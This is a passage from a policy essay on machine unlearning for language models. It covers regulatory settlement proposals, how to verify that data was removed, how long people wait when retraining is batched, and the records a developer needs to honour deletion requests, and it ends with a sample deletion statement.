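For settlements, Hutson and colleagues suggest ordering a company to remove unlawfully obtained data from its model if that is feasible, and to delete the model if it isn't. Many FTC orders last 20 years, so the company could have to report every deletion it carries out in that time.

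The threat of losing a valuable model would encourage companies to develop removal methods early, but also to exaggerate how well they work. Hutson and colleagues would let an order name methods such as targeted fine-tuning and adding noise to selected parameters, though nobody has proved that either removes data's influence from a large language model. A company could run one of these methods and declare success. Hutson and colleagues call for verification, such as tests before and after removal. The order should also define success in advance, for instance as a maximum distance from a named reference model.

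Two of their other recommendations would close loopholes. An order that relies on filters should state that filters satisfy a duty to control outputs, not a duty to delete. An order should also cover models derived from the original, such as a smaller model trained on its answers. Otherwise a company could delete the original model and keep much of what it learned in the smaller one.

Hutson and colleagues also propose joint guidance from American and European regulators, and a certificate for systems that are "unlearning-compliant". The guidance would help companies that now face different rules in the two regions. The certificate is less promising, because compliance depends on the data, the law and the person making the request. They also warn that companies might treat unlearning as a box to tick. A narrower certificate would be more useful, such as one confirming that a company keeps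 complete training logs and has shown that it can rerun training from them.

### How long people wait for the next model

If a developer handles deletion requests in batches, the people who made them have to wait for its next model. Ken Ziyu Liu points out in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that many companies retrain periodically anyway to keep their models competitive.

The wait depends on how often the developer starts a new model and how long it takes to train and test one. Suppose the developer fixes the training data for a yearly model on 1 January and releases it on 1 July. If Susan writes on 2 January, her page stays in that year's model. The first model without it comes out in July of the following year, 18 months after her request.

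If a new cycle starts every T months and a model takes L months to train and test, the longest wait is T + L months. If requests arrive evenly through the year, the average wait is T/2 + L months.

| New model | Time to train and test | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Every year | 2 months | 2 months | 8 months | 14 months |
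| Every quarter | 6 months | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months |
| Every quarter | 2 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |

Six months is a realistic training time, since OpenAI told the Munich court that a new model takes that long to train. Retraining every quarter would then require two training runs to be under way at any one time.

Even in the fastest case in the table, nobody gets a clean model within the GDPR's usual limit of one month, and only a third of people get one within the extended limit of three. California's limits of 45 and 90 days are about as hard to meet. To meet the three-month limit for everyone, a developer that needs two months per model would have to start a new one every month. Hutson and colleagues imagine a settlement that gives a company thirty days to update or retrain its models after each request. That might work for a small model, but with a large one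 the company would have to use something weaker than full retraining.

Batching can still be lawful if the developer acts in the meantime. The French data protection authority accepts a filter until the next retraining run. Within the first month, the developer can delete Susan's page from its stored training text, filter her number and tell her when it expects to release a model trained without the page. The filter has to cover every product that uses the old model. The developer should commit to a date for retraining, or the temporary filter may become permanent. A filter can't protect her if the developer has published the model's parameters. However good the filter is, someone who objects to the company's use of their data still has a complaint until the retrained model replaces the old one.

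Susan has to wait until the developer withdraws the old model. If the developer keeps it available for a year after the new one comes out, she waits that extra year.

Experts at the roundtable doubted that developers would adopt batching. Removing a lot of data at once might make the new model worse at other things. As model families mature, developers may also update an existing model instead of training from scratch. An updated model starts from the old parameters, so it can inherit the influence of the deleted data, just as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro could inherit hacking knowledge from K3. A regulator that accepts batching should therefore ask when the company will next train from scratch, since a new version may only be an update.

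If governments require periodic retraining, as Ken Ziyu Liu suggests, a yearly cycle with a filter in between seems more reasonable than a quarterly one, which would take about four times as much computation. If the filter fails, people at risk of serious harm shouldn't have to wait for the next retraining.

### What has to exist before training

A developer can leave Susan's page out of the next model only if it can find the page. Bogen and colleagues note that deletion laws tend to cover clearly defined records, such as the data in a user's account, while training text usually isn't organised by source or by the person it concerns. Even finding one address is difficult, because people write addresses in many ways. The roundtable's experts thought a developer could train a program to find every passage from the first Harry Potter book, but they thought doing this for every book might not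 be feasible.

The developer should record where and when it obtained each document, on what legal basis, and which other documents are nearly identical, so that a request about one page also leads to its copies. The developer also needs a list of what it has deleted, because its software may collect the same page again before the next training run. This list is sensitive, so it should store personal details such as phone numbers only as hashes. The hashes need to be computed with a secret key, since anyone who obtained the list could otherwise hash every possible phone number until one matched.

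OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* tells the public what kinds of data the company uses. It describes datasets of trillions of tokens and acknowledges that some may include personal information, but it doesn't help Susan find out whether her page is in any of them.

Experts at the roundtable also suggested training first on material that people are unlikely to want removed, and saving a checkpoint before adding anything riskier. If users' conversations make up only the last 5% of a training run, deleting one means repeating at most 5% of the run. This ordering does little for someone whose data was in the web text used at the start. Hutson and colleagues recommend splitting the data among separate models, as in SISA, or among specialised components. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can make an existing model such as Llama 3 405B compatible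 with these methods.

The training log also has to begin with the first update, or nobody can replay the run from the start. Each later deletion needs its own entry, with the search terms, the documents found, the models affected and the test results. OpenAI already records each erasure request so that it can verify that it complied. A regulator should be able to see what the company did as well as when it answered.

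### What a deletion statement could look like

A developer can put the essentials in a few lines: what it did, against what reference, under which duty and for whose benefit. Suppose Susan lives in France and writes on 10 January because a former partner is harassing her. The developer starts a new model every quarter and needs two months to train and test it. By June, it could send her this statement:

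> On 14 January we deleted the 14 pages we had found with your phone number from our training data, and began filtering the number from our chatbot's answers. The filter did not change the model. On 1 June we replaced that model with one trained from scratch without those pages, which is the standard we set for removing them. We searched for your number in 12 formats but may have missed other copies. With the filter switched off, the new model did not give the number in any of 1,000 attempts. We did this under Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR, to protect you from a person who was harassing you.
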